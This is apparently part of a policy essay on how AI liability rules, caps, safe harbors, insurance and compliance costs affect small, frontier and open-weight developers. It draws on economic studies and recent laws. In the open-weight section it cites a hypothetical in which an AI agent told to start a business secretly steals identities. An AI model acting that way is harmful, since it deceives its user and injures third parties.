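The best-known evidence that liability encourages small firms comes from *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990). The paper examines dangers such as workplace carcinogens, which can take decades to cause disease. By the time workers fall ill, a small company may have spent its money or closed. A large company could therefore protect its assets by handing its most dangerous work to a small one.

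They compared the number of small firms in 1967, before courts routinely applied strict liability to injury claims, with the number in 1980, when they did. If companies were avoiding liability, the number should have grown most in the industries where workers were exposed to the most carcinogens, and it did. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, reports their estimate of a 20% increase in small corporations across the US economy.

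That is a large effect, but it doesn't necessarily mean 20% more competitors. The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, point out that Ringleb and Wiggins don't report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. A chemical company that turns one dangerous process into a separate corporation adds to the count of small firms without giving its customers another supplier.

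Some of the firms seem to have been separate suppliers. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb (1992) used the same data in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability* and found that companies facing more legal risk were less likely to carry out every stage of production themselves, while small firms' share of the work grew. But a small contractor that takes on a large company's most dangerous task competes little with that company.

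Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, questions whether the new firms were avoiding liability. In the paper's model, every firm can pay its victims in full, so nobody gains by splitting up a company or going bankrupt. New firms can still enter because liability changes the most efficient size for a firm.

In Hamilton's worked example, an accident at a firm with output y does damage of

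b + βy²,

where b is a fixed amount and the rest grows with the square of output. The output with the lowest average cost is √(b/β). If a legal change makes firms pay four times as much for the part that grows with output, the best size for a firm falls by half. Existing firms shrink and others enter to serve the customers they give up. The number of firms nearly doubles, provided that the higher price doesn't drive away many buyers.

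The same equation gives the opposite result when the fixed part, b, grows. If b rises fourfold, the best firm size doubles, and at most half as many firms remain. A risk of catastrophe that comes with each AI model, whatever its sales, looks more like b. So even if Hamilton is right about the carcinogen industries, the equation suggests that heavier liability for AI catastrophes would leave fewer, larger developers.

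A cap below the damage would save money for the new firms in Hamilton's model, because they pay their victims in full. Firms that exist because they can't pay full damages would gain nothing from a cap higher than their assets, and they would lose business if the cap made large companies willing to take the dangerous work back.

*Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) offers a partial test. The number of states that held polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste sites rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 by 1995. Alberini and Austin compared the number of chemical spills in states with and without strict liability over that period, taking into account how many manufacturing plants of different sizes each state had.

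In the strict liability states, a 10% increase in the number of plants with fewer than 20 workers was associated with about 11% more acid spills, while the number of larger plants made no significant difference. Where the law required proof of negligence, acid spills increased with the number of larger plants and decreased with the number of small ones. Chlorine spills also increased with the number of small plants under strict liability. The evidence for ammonia was weaker. For the solvents studied, the two kinds of state differed little after adjusting for the mix of industries.

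This fits the idea that dangerous work moves to firms with less to lose. But small plants made up about the same share of all plants with or without strict liability, and that share rose only from 67% to 70% nationally while many states were adopting it. A later version of the study, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, likewise concluded that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes without necessarily growing in number.

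These data count plants and their workers, not companies and their assets, so some of the small plants may have belonged to rich corporations. Still, they are a reason to doubt that stricter liability usually leads many new firms to form. There is stronger evidence that it changes which firms do the dangerous work.

### Oil tankers

Oil shipping looks at first like the clearest case of firms splitting up to avoid liability. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which in effect removed the dollar caps on what a shipper could owe for a spill.

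Van 't Veld and colleagues describe how companies began looking for ways to avoid liability almost at once. Shell and Elf Aquitaine said they would send less oil to the United States in their own ships. Refiners that used to take ownership of oil at the foreign port began to wait until it reached the refinery. A Texas trader offered to own the oil during the voyage, and bear the risk, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Some shipowners prepared to put each tanker in its own company, so that victims of a spill could claim that ship but not the rest of the fleet.

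Companies with a single ship owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. But the Act was only about a year old in 1991, and there is no figure for 1989 or 1990, so part of the increase may have come before it passed and for other reasons.

One owner can control 20 companies with one ship each, so the increase also doesn't show that the market became more competitive. Hansmann and Kraakman note that if setting up such companies costs nothing, limited liability doesn't tend to make the whole business too small. Its managers can run it at any size and divide it only on paper.

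Oil companies seem to have done the opposite of what Shell announced. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) found that they contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez spill raised their liability. Its explanation is that a contractor with few assets takes less care and has more accidents, and the company that hired it can end up bearing some of the cost. That cost may outweigh what the company saves by leaving the contractor to face the lawsuits.

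### Thin subsidiaries in AI

An AI developer might try the shipowners' method by creating a subsidiary with few assets to offer its riskiest services. If an agent sold by the subsidiary caused a disaster, the victims could take what the subsidiary owned, and the parent would argue that it was only a shareholder. Companies in other industries have done this openly. Hansmann and Kraakman cite the tobacco company Philip Morris, which set up a holding company partly to protect each business from the others' debts.

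Using a thinly capitalized subsidiary to limit liability would work less well for a frontier developer than for a shipowner. Limited liability protects a shareholder from the subsidiary's debts, but not from claims for the shareholder's own negligence. If the parent trained the model and designed its safeguards, victims could sue the parent directly. To move the training into the subsidiary as well, the parent would have to give it the model and billions of dollars' worth of computing, so the subsidiary would no longer be thinly capitalized.

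The firms Ringleb and Wiggins studied could also close long before their workers fell ill. State laws commonly let victims pursue a dissolved company's shareholders for three to five years, which is little help when a disease takes 20 years to appear. By contrast, the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or epidemic would probably know of the harm within months, though tracing it to a particular model might take longer.

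The more likely route is for developers to leave dangerous uses to other companies. A developer could sell access to its model through an interface and let small firms build the agents that trade securities or run chemical plants. Those firms would take on much of the legal risk, and many would have few assets to lose. This could bring in many new deployers without adding any competitors at the frontier. Channeling liability to the developer, as Cristian Trout has proposed, would stop developers from shifting risk this way, because victims would no longer have to rely on the deployer's assets.

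LoPucki proposes making whoever controls a company liable for the harm it does. This would stop a large developer from avoiding liability by operating through a subsidiary with few assets, but an independent start-up whose founders had little money would remain judgment-proof.

A cap would also weaken the motive for using subsidiaries. Suppose the large firm in the example could move all its catastrophic risk into a subsidiary worth $1 billion. Without a cap, its expected payment would fall from $100 million a year to $1 million, a gain of $99 million. With the $20 billion cap, the gain would be only $19 million, which might be less than the cost of running a separate company. If the firm therefore kept the risk in the parent, victims could collect up to $20 billion instead of the subsidiary's $1 billion. So if large developers could avoid liability in this way, a cap might leave victims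 better off than unlimited liability would.

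## How the cost of qualifying falls on firms of different size

Qualifying for most safe harbors costs money, and much of that cost is fixed. A developer has to write a risk framework and test its model for the same dangers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Suppose a developer must spend $5 million a year on tests, audits and paperwork to qualify for the $20 billion cap in the earlier example. The cap saves the large firm an expected $80 million a year, for a net gain of $75 million, and the $5 million is only 0.01% of its revenue. The small firm would spend 5% of its revenue and save nothing on damages, because the cap is far above its wealth. Even full immunity would save it only $1 million a year, so it would need to save another $4 million in legal fees to break even. It would probably choose not to qualify.

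If qualifying costs F a year and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, qualifying for full immunity is financially worthwhile for a firm worth more than F/p. If qualifying only caps liability at C, the firm must be worth more than C + F/p.

| Cost of qualifying | Chance of catastrophe | Full immunity pays for firms worth more than | $20 billion cap pays for firms worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
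| $5 million | 0.1% a year | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| $5 million | 1% a year | $0.5 billion | $20.5 billion |
| $500,000 | 0.1% a year | $0.5 billion | $20.5 billion |

Cheap certification would therefore bring the small firm into a scheme that offered full immunity, but it would not make the $20 billion cap useful to that firm. The prospect of growth doesn't change this much, because a small firm can usually wait and qualify once it has more to lose.

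### When staying outside is expensive

A small firm that does not qualify keeps its old costs, while its large competitor's costs fall by 0.15% of revenue. This disadvantage is mild, but customers or courts could make it much worse.

Suppose hospitals and banks account for half of the small firm's sales, or $50 million a year, and start to insist on certified suppliers. The firm will pay the $5 million to qualify if it earns more than 10 cents of profit on each dollar of those sales. The scheme is still legally voluntary, but the firm now spends 5% of its revenue on qualifying.

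Courts could have a similar effect by treating certification as the standard of care, the level of caution they expect of a reasonable firm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a certificate that would show a developer had met a heightened standard of care. Ball expects frontier firms' practices to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, likewise suggests that the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice may shape what people expect of developers worldwide.

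If the lack of a certificate raised the small firm's chance of losing in court from 30% to 60%, its expected payment for catastrophes would rise from $300,000 to $600,000 a year. That increase wouldn't justify spending $5 million to qualify. But on a single $50 million claim over a chatbot's bad advice, the same rise in the chance of losing would add $15 million to the firm's expected payment. A firm that faced one such claim every three years would lose an expected $5 million a year by not qualifying, which is about what qualifying would cost.

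### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows when this happens, using a model with one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small competitors that sell as much as they profitably can at that price. If a rule makes each extra sale more expensive for the small firms, they sell less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its average cost does.

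If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

m × s/(s + d),

where m is the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more sale, s is how much more they would sell for each dollar on the price, and d is how much less customers would buy. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the small firms' costs and 20 cents to the dominant firm's, and s and d are equal. The price rises by 50 cents, so the dominant firm makes 30 cents more on each sale. If customers can easily do without the product, d is large and the price hardly moves.

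A company that sells below cost to ruin a competitor has to lose money first and hope to recover it later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if every competitor stays in business.

A yearly audit doesn't fit this model well, because it costs the same however much a firm sells and so doesn't raise the cost of an additional sale. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (2015) shows that a fixed cost can still help a large firm by driving a competitor out of the market or keeping one from entering.

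This result holds in most standard models of competition between a few firms. Suppose that, before fixed costs, one firm alone in a market would make $36 million a year, two firms would make $16 million each, and three would make $9 million each. (These are the proportions in a simple version of the Cournot model, in which firms choose how much to produce.) If each firm has fixed costs of $10 million, two can survive, and each makes $6 million. If a new rule raises fixed costs to $16 million each, two firms would make no profit, so one leaves and the survivor makes $20 million. Even if the survivor's own fixed costs had risen to $29 million, almost twice its competitor's, it would make $7 million, which is more than it made before the rule.

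The argument applies less well to a safe harbor than to a duty, since a competitor can turn down a voluntary scheme unless its customers or the courts punish it for doing so. It also depends on the larger firms gaining enough from a competitor's exit. A $5 million requirement wouldn't drive Google out of the market, and OpenAI would gain little from the exit of a firm with $100 million in sales.

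Incumbents, however, may pay much less than $5 million extra. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared frontier AI laws through June 2026 and found that modest measures that mirrored existing industry practice had become law, while the strictest had failed (*Toward a Federal Framework*). A company that already tests its models and publishes the results has little more to do under such a law. An entrant with no safety team would have to pay for all of this work, although it might have wanted some of it done anyway.

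### What AI rules ask for

The conditions in AI safe harbors overlap heavily with the duties in frontier AI laws. Some of the costs of meeting them are fixed for each company or model, but others grow with use.

| Requirement | Example | What the cost mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Tests for catastrophic risk before a developer releases a model | Number and ability of models |
| Outside audits | A yearly audit of large developers in Illinois from 2028 | Size and complexity of the company |
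| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights from theft | Value of the model to thieves |
| Reporting | Illinois: safety incidents within 72 hours. EU code: 2 to 10 days, depending on the harm | A fixed staff, plus the number of incidents |
| Monitoring | Detection of illicit requests, one of the safeguards Ball lists | Amount of use |

Illinois's SB 315 adds some smaller tasks for large developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, lists a yearly disclosure statement and an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns. The developer must also keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

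The EU code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so a small provider would mostly deal with the other two.

### Estimates of the cost

The most specific estimate for a frontier law comes from Rinehart (2025), an opponent of New York's RAISE Act who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart gave several leading language models the text of the act and asked how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart had earlier compared language models' estimates for three AI bills with the official ones. The models' estimates often had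 similar initial costs but higher continuing costs.

At $150 an hour, a generous figure for staff time, the first year would cost about $160,000 to $420,000. That is at most 0.4% of the small firm's revenue and less than a tenth of the $5 million in the example. If a certificate cost that much and brought full immunity, the small firm would gain by qualifying. So even an opponent's estimate gives little support to the claim that this kind of paperwork would shut out small developers.

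The estimate has serious weaknesses, though. It counts only hours of work, leaving out auditors' fees and the computing needed to test a large model. The language models' estimates for later years differed nearly sixfold at the widest, which suggests that they were partly guesswork. The bill has also changed since Rinehart wrote in June 2025.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate by Koh and colleagues that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of AI system. That figure doesn't show what following the code of practice would cost the developer of a general-purpose model. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code says only that work on the most serious risks deserves a significant investment of time and resources.

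Neither estimate covers SB 315 or California's SB 53. SB 53 mostly requires policies and reports, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, so its cost may be close to Rinehart's range. The cost of SB 315 is harder to estimate because of the audit.

An audit could cost far more than the paperwork. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions about safety. Nobody was carrying out such audits at the end of 2025, so there was no going rate. Outside assessment was voluntary, only a few developers took part, and most evaluators had no more access to the models than an ordinary user. In the example, Google's revenue is 500 times the start-up's. A start-up with one model and one data center should cost less to audit than Google, but probably not 500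 times less.

Approval can also cost less for experienced firms. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, notes that in product approval generally, companies with more products tend to get quicker decisions and need less evidence. It suggests using fees from developers to subsidize small firms and new entrants.

AI may lower the cost of qualifying. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI agents to take over much of the testing, incident monitoring and report writing, though not physical tasks such as guarding a data center. They propose that some AI rules take effect only once automation has pushed the cost of compliance below a set level. This would help small firms most, since they have the fewest sales to spread the cost over. An independent auditor would still charge a fee, however much of its work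 it automated.

### Compliance costs across American firms

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) found that mid-sized firms spend the largest share of their budgets on complying with regulation. If only fixed costs mattered, the smallest firms would spend the largest share.

"The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States" estimates how much of each occupation's work is compliance by scoring 19,636 job tasks on how closely each relates to regulation. It applies these estimates to government survey data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. Under the narrowest definition of compliance, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on it. A broader definition that includes taxes gives 3.33%.

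The share of the wage bill spent on compliance was about 47% higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms, and 18% higher than at the largest. The share was therefore about 25% higher at the largest firms than at the smallest (1.47 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.25). The pattern remained when Trebbi and colleagues compared firms within the same industry and state, and when they followed individual firms as they changed size.

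They attribute the rise to exemptions that firms lose as they grow and the later fall to fixed costs, which large firms can spread by hiring specialists. They found no evidence that inspectors' treatment of small firms explained the pattern.

The study probably understates the burden on entrants. It leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, as well as the firms that never opened because of that cost. It also leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, on whom small companies may rely more. Headcount is also a less reliable measure of a firm's size in AI, where a company with 500 employees can be worth tens of billions of dollars.

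### Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Economists have used it to study how a costly rule that applies to firms of every size affects competition.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with advertising, audience measurement and other services through 2018. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers. They were more likely to keep the big suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%.

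In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law to six months after it and found much the same. Google lost proportionally less business than other firms, so its share of the shrinking market grew. Less popular websites changed their behavior most.

The suppliers' compliance costs may not have been the main cause. Websites chose which suppliers to drop, and under the GDPR a website can share responsibility for its supplier's violations. Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may prefer large suppliers because they offer a better product or lower legal risk. A hospital choosing an AI developer would have similar reasons to pick a large one, even if certification were free.

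The effect on the market as a whole had disappeared by the end of 2018. In advertising, which regulators examined most closely, concentration was still 6.3% higher than before, after an initial jump of 25.3%. The rebound is hard to interpret because European regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have returned to small suppliers because they no longer feared enforcement. The use of outside suppliers had also been growing for years, so it would have partly recovered anyway. The initial drop in their use is more convincing evidence, since three-quarters of it happened within two days of the deadline.

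Other studies suggest that the average cost was modest but that small firms bore more of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews research that found technology firms' profits fell 2.1% and production costs rose 0.1% to 0.6%. It concludes that uniform duties burden small firms more. Phone apps that earn almost nothing can't cover much of a fixed cost, and a working paper that O'Keefe and Frazier cite found that the law led about a third of the apps on Google's store to leave.

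### The copyright safe harbor

Qualifying for the US copyright safe harbor was cheap for websites at first. A site that hosts users' material mainly has to remove infringing material when notified, name an agent to receive complaints, and have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. The law doesn't require it to search for infringement.

YouTube went further in 2007 with Content ID, a system that automatically compares uploads with files supplied by copyright owners. By 2018 Google had spent more than $100 million on it. American law still doesn't require filters, but in 2019 the EU told large sharing platforms to make their best efforts to keep out works that copyright owners had identified. This came close to making one incumbent's voluntary practice a legal requirement in Europe. The EU gave lighter duties to services less than three years old with under €10 million in yearly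 turnover.

Meeting the American conditions didn't always save a small site either. Universal Music sued Veoh, a video site that competed with YouTube, in 2007. Veoh won in the trial court in 2009 because it qualified for the safe harbor, and it won again on appeal in 2011. By the time of the appeal ruling it had gone bankrupt, and its founder partly blamed the legal battles. If a firm has to prove in court that it qualifies for a safe harbor, it may save little in legal fees, and saving those fees was a small AI firm's best reason to pay to qualify.

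### Revenue thresholds

Supporters of the frontier laws can answer that small firms are exempt from the expensive parts. For a firm at the $500 million revenue threshold in California, New York and Illinois, $5 million in compliance costs is 1% of revenue, and the top of Rinehart's range is less than 0.1%. New York's legislature originally based its threshold on the cost of computing, which would have covered a start-up with an expensive model and no sales. Lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to use revenue instead, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

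The thresholds in these three laws are a good answer to the complaint that safety duties crush start-ups. Other AI laws have no such threshold. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data. The federal draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Obernolte would override that law and spare start-ups and open-source developers from this kind of reporting, according to Trahan's office.

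A threshold can also discourage growth. Fortune (2024), in an article on compliance costs by firm size, describes exemptions as helping small firms enter a market but making it harder for them to expand. If crossing the $500 million line costs a developer $5 million a year and it makes 10 cents on each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $50 million in sales to cover the cost. A company growing as fast as Anthropic did over the past year would add that much in about two weeks. A slower-growing one might delay expanding or sell itself to a larger company.

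A small firm that is exempt from the duties can still be sued. If it wants the safe harbor, it has to meet the conditions, whatever its revenue. Its customers can also set their own conditions. Illinois will require large developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit, and a bank that has read OpenAI's may well ask a start-up for the same documents.

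## How unlimited exposure reaches small and open-weight developers

Bankruptcy limits what a small firm pays its victims, but legal risk can keep the firm from operating even if no victim ever wins a case. The firm owes legal fees before the verdict, and insurers, investors and customers act on what might happen in court. The argument that unlimited liability keeps small developers out of the market rests mainly on these effects.

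### Legal bills

In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. If a negligence case cost $3 million to defend, that would be 3% of a year's revenue for the small firm in the earlier examples and 0.006% for the large one. A start-up with $10 million in the bank might settle a claim it would probably have won. Veoh went bankrupt while winning its copyright case, and suppliers of implant materials left their market because of similar costs.

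AI cases are likely to be expensive. A negligence case can depend on a developer's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and Axios notes that norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. Both sides therefore need experts and many internal documents. Strict liability would make each case cheaper by removing the dispute over whether the developer took reasonable care, but developers would lose more cases.

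Small developers may attract fewer suits, because lawyers who work for a share of the award prefer defendants who can pay. By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. The mother who sued Character.AI in Florida also sued Google.

A cap on catastrophic damages would do nothing about these bills, and a safe harbor didn't spare Veoh from them.

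### Insurers

Liability insurance usually pays for lawyers as well as damages, so a small firm that loses its cover must pay for both itself. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes the policies that developers typically hold. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance may apply if an agent gives wrong information or makes a payment it shouldn't have. General liability insurance may apply if a physical product containing AI injures someone, and a few cyber policies may apply if an agent opens a security hole.

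Few of these policies mention AI. In 2025 insurance brokers generally expected the policies to cover most of the AI accidents that had occurred by then, partly because courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor. Insurers have since been removing the ambiguity. In August 2026 they appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler 2026). By November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, and most businesses hadn't checked theirs, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas 2026).

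Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose contributors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, also found that exclusions were growing, though most cover for AI agents was still "silent", meaning that policies neither mentioned nor priced it.

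Large developers also have gaps in their insurance, especially for catastrophes. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These policies also limit the payment for any one claim. No company seems able to buy more than about $20 billion of private coverage across all its policies.

Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its October 2026 IPO filing. The company said its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that even the insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies list almost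 every conceivable danger in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

Anthropic's IPO filing also shows that the company's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's recent revenue, but more than a year's revenue for any dedicated model developer except Anthropic and OpenAI. A cap on liability for catastrophes wouldn't have helped, since it wouldn't cover copyright claims.

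A large developer can pay most claims from its own funds, but a small one needs insurance. For catastrophes, though, a small firm has little reason to want it. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion faces a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion accident. If it buys $500 million of cover, it pays a premium of at least $500,000 a year and still goes bankrupt if the accident happens, so only the victims gain. The lack of catastrophe insurance would therefore keep this firm out of the market only if a law or a customer required it to have some, in which case an insurer's refusal would work like a ban.

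Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favors compulsory catastrophe insurance, but only for a few major developers, ideally through an insurer they own together. This would exempt most start-ups from the requirement.

For everyday claims, small firms have more reason to worry about the price of insurance. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) compares AI insurance with cyber insurance, where insurers couldn't measure each customer's security and so set most premiums by revenue or industry. If AI insurers do the same, small and large firms will pay about the same share of their revenue in premiums. But a start-up will get no discount for being careful, and may have trouble absorbing a sudden increase. Cyber insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums after an unexpected wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020.

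New insurers may fill some of the gap. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). The $10 million it raised wouldn't cover a single $50 million claim. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover worth billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards.

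The same report advises insurers to exclude losses that originate with the company supplying the model. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. The exclusion makes sense for insurers, but it would leave a small business that builds on one of those models without cover for the failure it can do least to prevent. Allen (2026) proposes in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the government help develop a market for AI insurance.

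### Investors

Shareholders can normally lose only what they put in, and people who invest in start-ups expect many of them to fail. A 0.1% yearly chance of a ruinous catastrophe adds about half a percentage point to the risk of failure over five years, and a 1% yearly chance adds about five points. An investor would notice the larger figure, but would probably worry more about whether the product sells.

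A lawsuit already in progress is a bigger obstacle, because investors can't easily value a company that faces a claim of unknown size, and anyone who buys the company may acquire the claim with it. Plaintiffs sometimes sue the investors too. Universal Music sued three of Veoh's investors along with the company, and although the courts dismissed the claims against them, the investors first had to defend themselves.

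Unlimited liability hasn't stopped investors from funding frontier developers. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), without any general cap on its liability. That is only weak evidence about smaller firms, because Anthropic's investors could hope for enormous profits to offset the risk. Still, anyone who claims that investors won't fund developers without a cap has to explain Anthropic's funding.

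### Business customers

Large customers often ask a supplier for an indemnity, a promise to cover their losses if someone sues them over the product. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities in its filing. An indemnity protects the customer only up to the amount the supplier can pay.

A start-up worth $1 billion might be able to keep a promise to cover a $50 million claim. It could pay at most a fifth of a $5 billion claim, and probably much less, because most of a start-up's value lies in future sales that would disappear after a disaster. Start-ups are therefore at the greatest disadvantage when selling to customers that could face very large claims, such as banks, hospitals and power companies.

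Trout notes that companies practically need general liability and cyber insurance to sell to large businesses. If an insurer excludes AI from a start-up's coverage, the start-up may lose customers even if nobody has sued it.

A $20 billion cap on the developer's liability wouldn't solve this problem, because the start-up's indemnity would still be worth no more than the start-up itself. Channeling all liability to the developer would solve it for the harms covered, because victims couldn't sue the hospital, and the hospital therefore wouldn't need an indemnity.

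Suppliers can cap their liability to customers by contract, but those caps don't bind third parties whom the product injures. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic warned investors its contractual caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" when an autonomous agent does harm. A small developer might avoid this problem by selling through a cloud company that provides its own indemnity, but it would have to share its revenue and depend on a much larger firm.

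### Developers who publish their weights

Open-weight developers have these problems and some of their own. They can't control copies of their models or stop anyone from training the safeguards out of them. A closed developer, by contrast, can try to block a new kind of misuse the same day it discovers it.

Open-weight developers also have trouble charging for the risk. Suppose a developer's expected liability is one cent for every million tokens its model processes, no matter who hosts the model. A closed developer can cover this by raising its price from $0.70 to $0.71 per million tokens. An open-weight developer that hosts a tenth of its model's use, with other companies hosting the rest, has to recover the liability for all of that use from its own customers. Its price therefore rises from $0.13 to $0.23, but those customers can get the same model from another host for $0.13.

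Critics of developer liability argue that it would end open releases. They reason that if each new copy of a model adds to what its developer might owe, and the developer can't control the copies after release, the only safe choice is not to publish. They used this argument against SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

Supporters of liability can reply that the risk is real, and that if the developer doesn't pay for the harm, the victims will. Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that customers can punish an unsafe supplier by leaving, but third parties can't. An open-weight developer can also reduce the risk before release by testing the model, removing dangerous material from the training data, or keeping its most capable model private. Since it can't correct a mistake after release, it has more reason than a closed developer to be careful beforehand.

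The critics' better argument is that a company that gives its model away receives little of what the copies are worth to researchers and businesses. If it had to pay for all the harm those copies did, it might hold back even models that would do far more good than harm. But that is at least as good a reason to subsidize useful releases as to leave victims uncompensated.

A developer's exposure depends heavily on whether it is liable for altered copies of its model. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would sometimes make the developer liable when an AI system did something that would be a tort if a person did it. The victim would have to show that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. In Weil's example, the developer would be liable if a user asked an agent to start a profitable internet business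 and the agent secretly stole people's identities. But if a criminal removed a model's safeguards to steal identities, the developer wouldn't be liable under this rule, because the criminal intended the theft. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make developers liable for altered copies of their frontier models, but only for catastrophes.

The effect also depends on who publishes the model.

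| Publisher | What victims could collect | Likely response to unlimited liability |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit or volunteers | Very little, unless a university or other rich institution is also liable | Carry on until someone sues, or stop if the institution objects |
| Start-up | Its cash and whatever its business would still fetch | Publish less and sell more hosted access |
| Large company | All or most of the damages | Stop publishing models that earn it little |
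| Foreign developer with no US assets | Little or nothing in practice | Carry on as before |

Under unlimited liability, a large company may well be the first to stop publishing open models. Meta has far more to lose than a start-up and could survive without them. If Meta stopped and poorer developers continued, victims would be less likely to collect any damages. So far the lack of a cap hasn't stopped Meta or Amazon from publishing models. But strict liability probably doesn't apply to published weights today, so their behavior is weak evidence of what they would do under a tougher rule.

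Foreign developers could gain from American liability rules. Most of what US companies spend on open models already goes to Chinese ones. An American victim can sue a Chinese developer but would struggle to collect damages from assets in China. A rule that made only developers liable would therefore burden Meta and American start-ups while barely affecting Moonshot AI or DeepSeek.

That advantage would shrink if courts also held the American companies that host and deploy these models responsible. Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that such companies may deserve a share of the liability when their choices contribute to the harm. A bank that might have to pay for a Chinese model's mistakes has a reason to spend more on a model from a supplier it can sue. An American start-up with decent insurance could then win business it now loses on price.

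### Liability costs and training costs

These channels are plausible, but they affect entry only if the costs are large relative to a developer's other costs. The table compares three hypothetical firms. Each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, and each wins one ordinary lawsuit every three years after spending $3 million on its defense. The frontier entrant spends $140 million a year on models, about the cost of the 10²⁶-operation training run in the earlier example. The percentages are shares of each firm's spending on models.

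| | Start-up that adapts an open model | Frontier entrant | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | $10 million | $1 billion | $500 billion |
| Yearly spending on models | $1 million | $140 million | $20 billion |
| Expected payment for catastrophes | $10,000 (1%) | $1 million (0.7%) | $100 million (0.5%) |
| Legal bills | $1 million (100%) | $1 million (0.7%) | $1 million (0.005%) |

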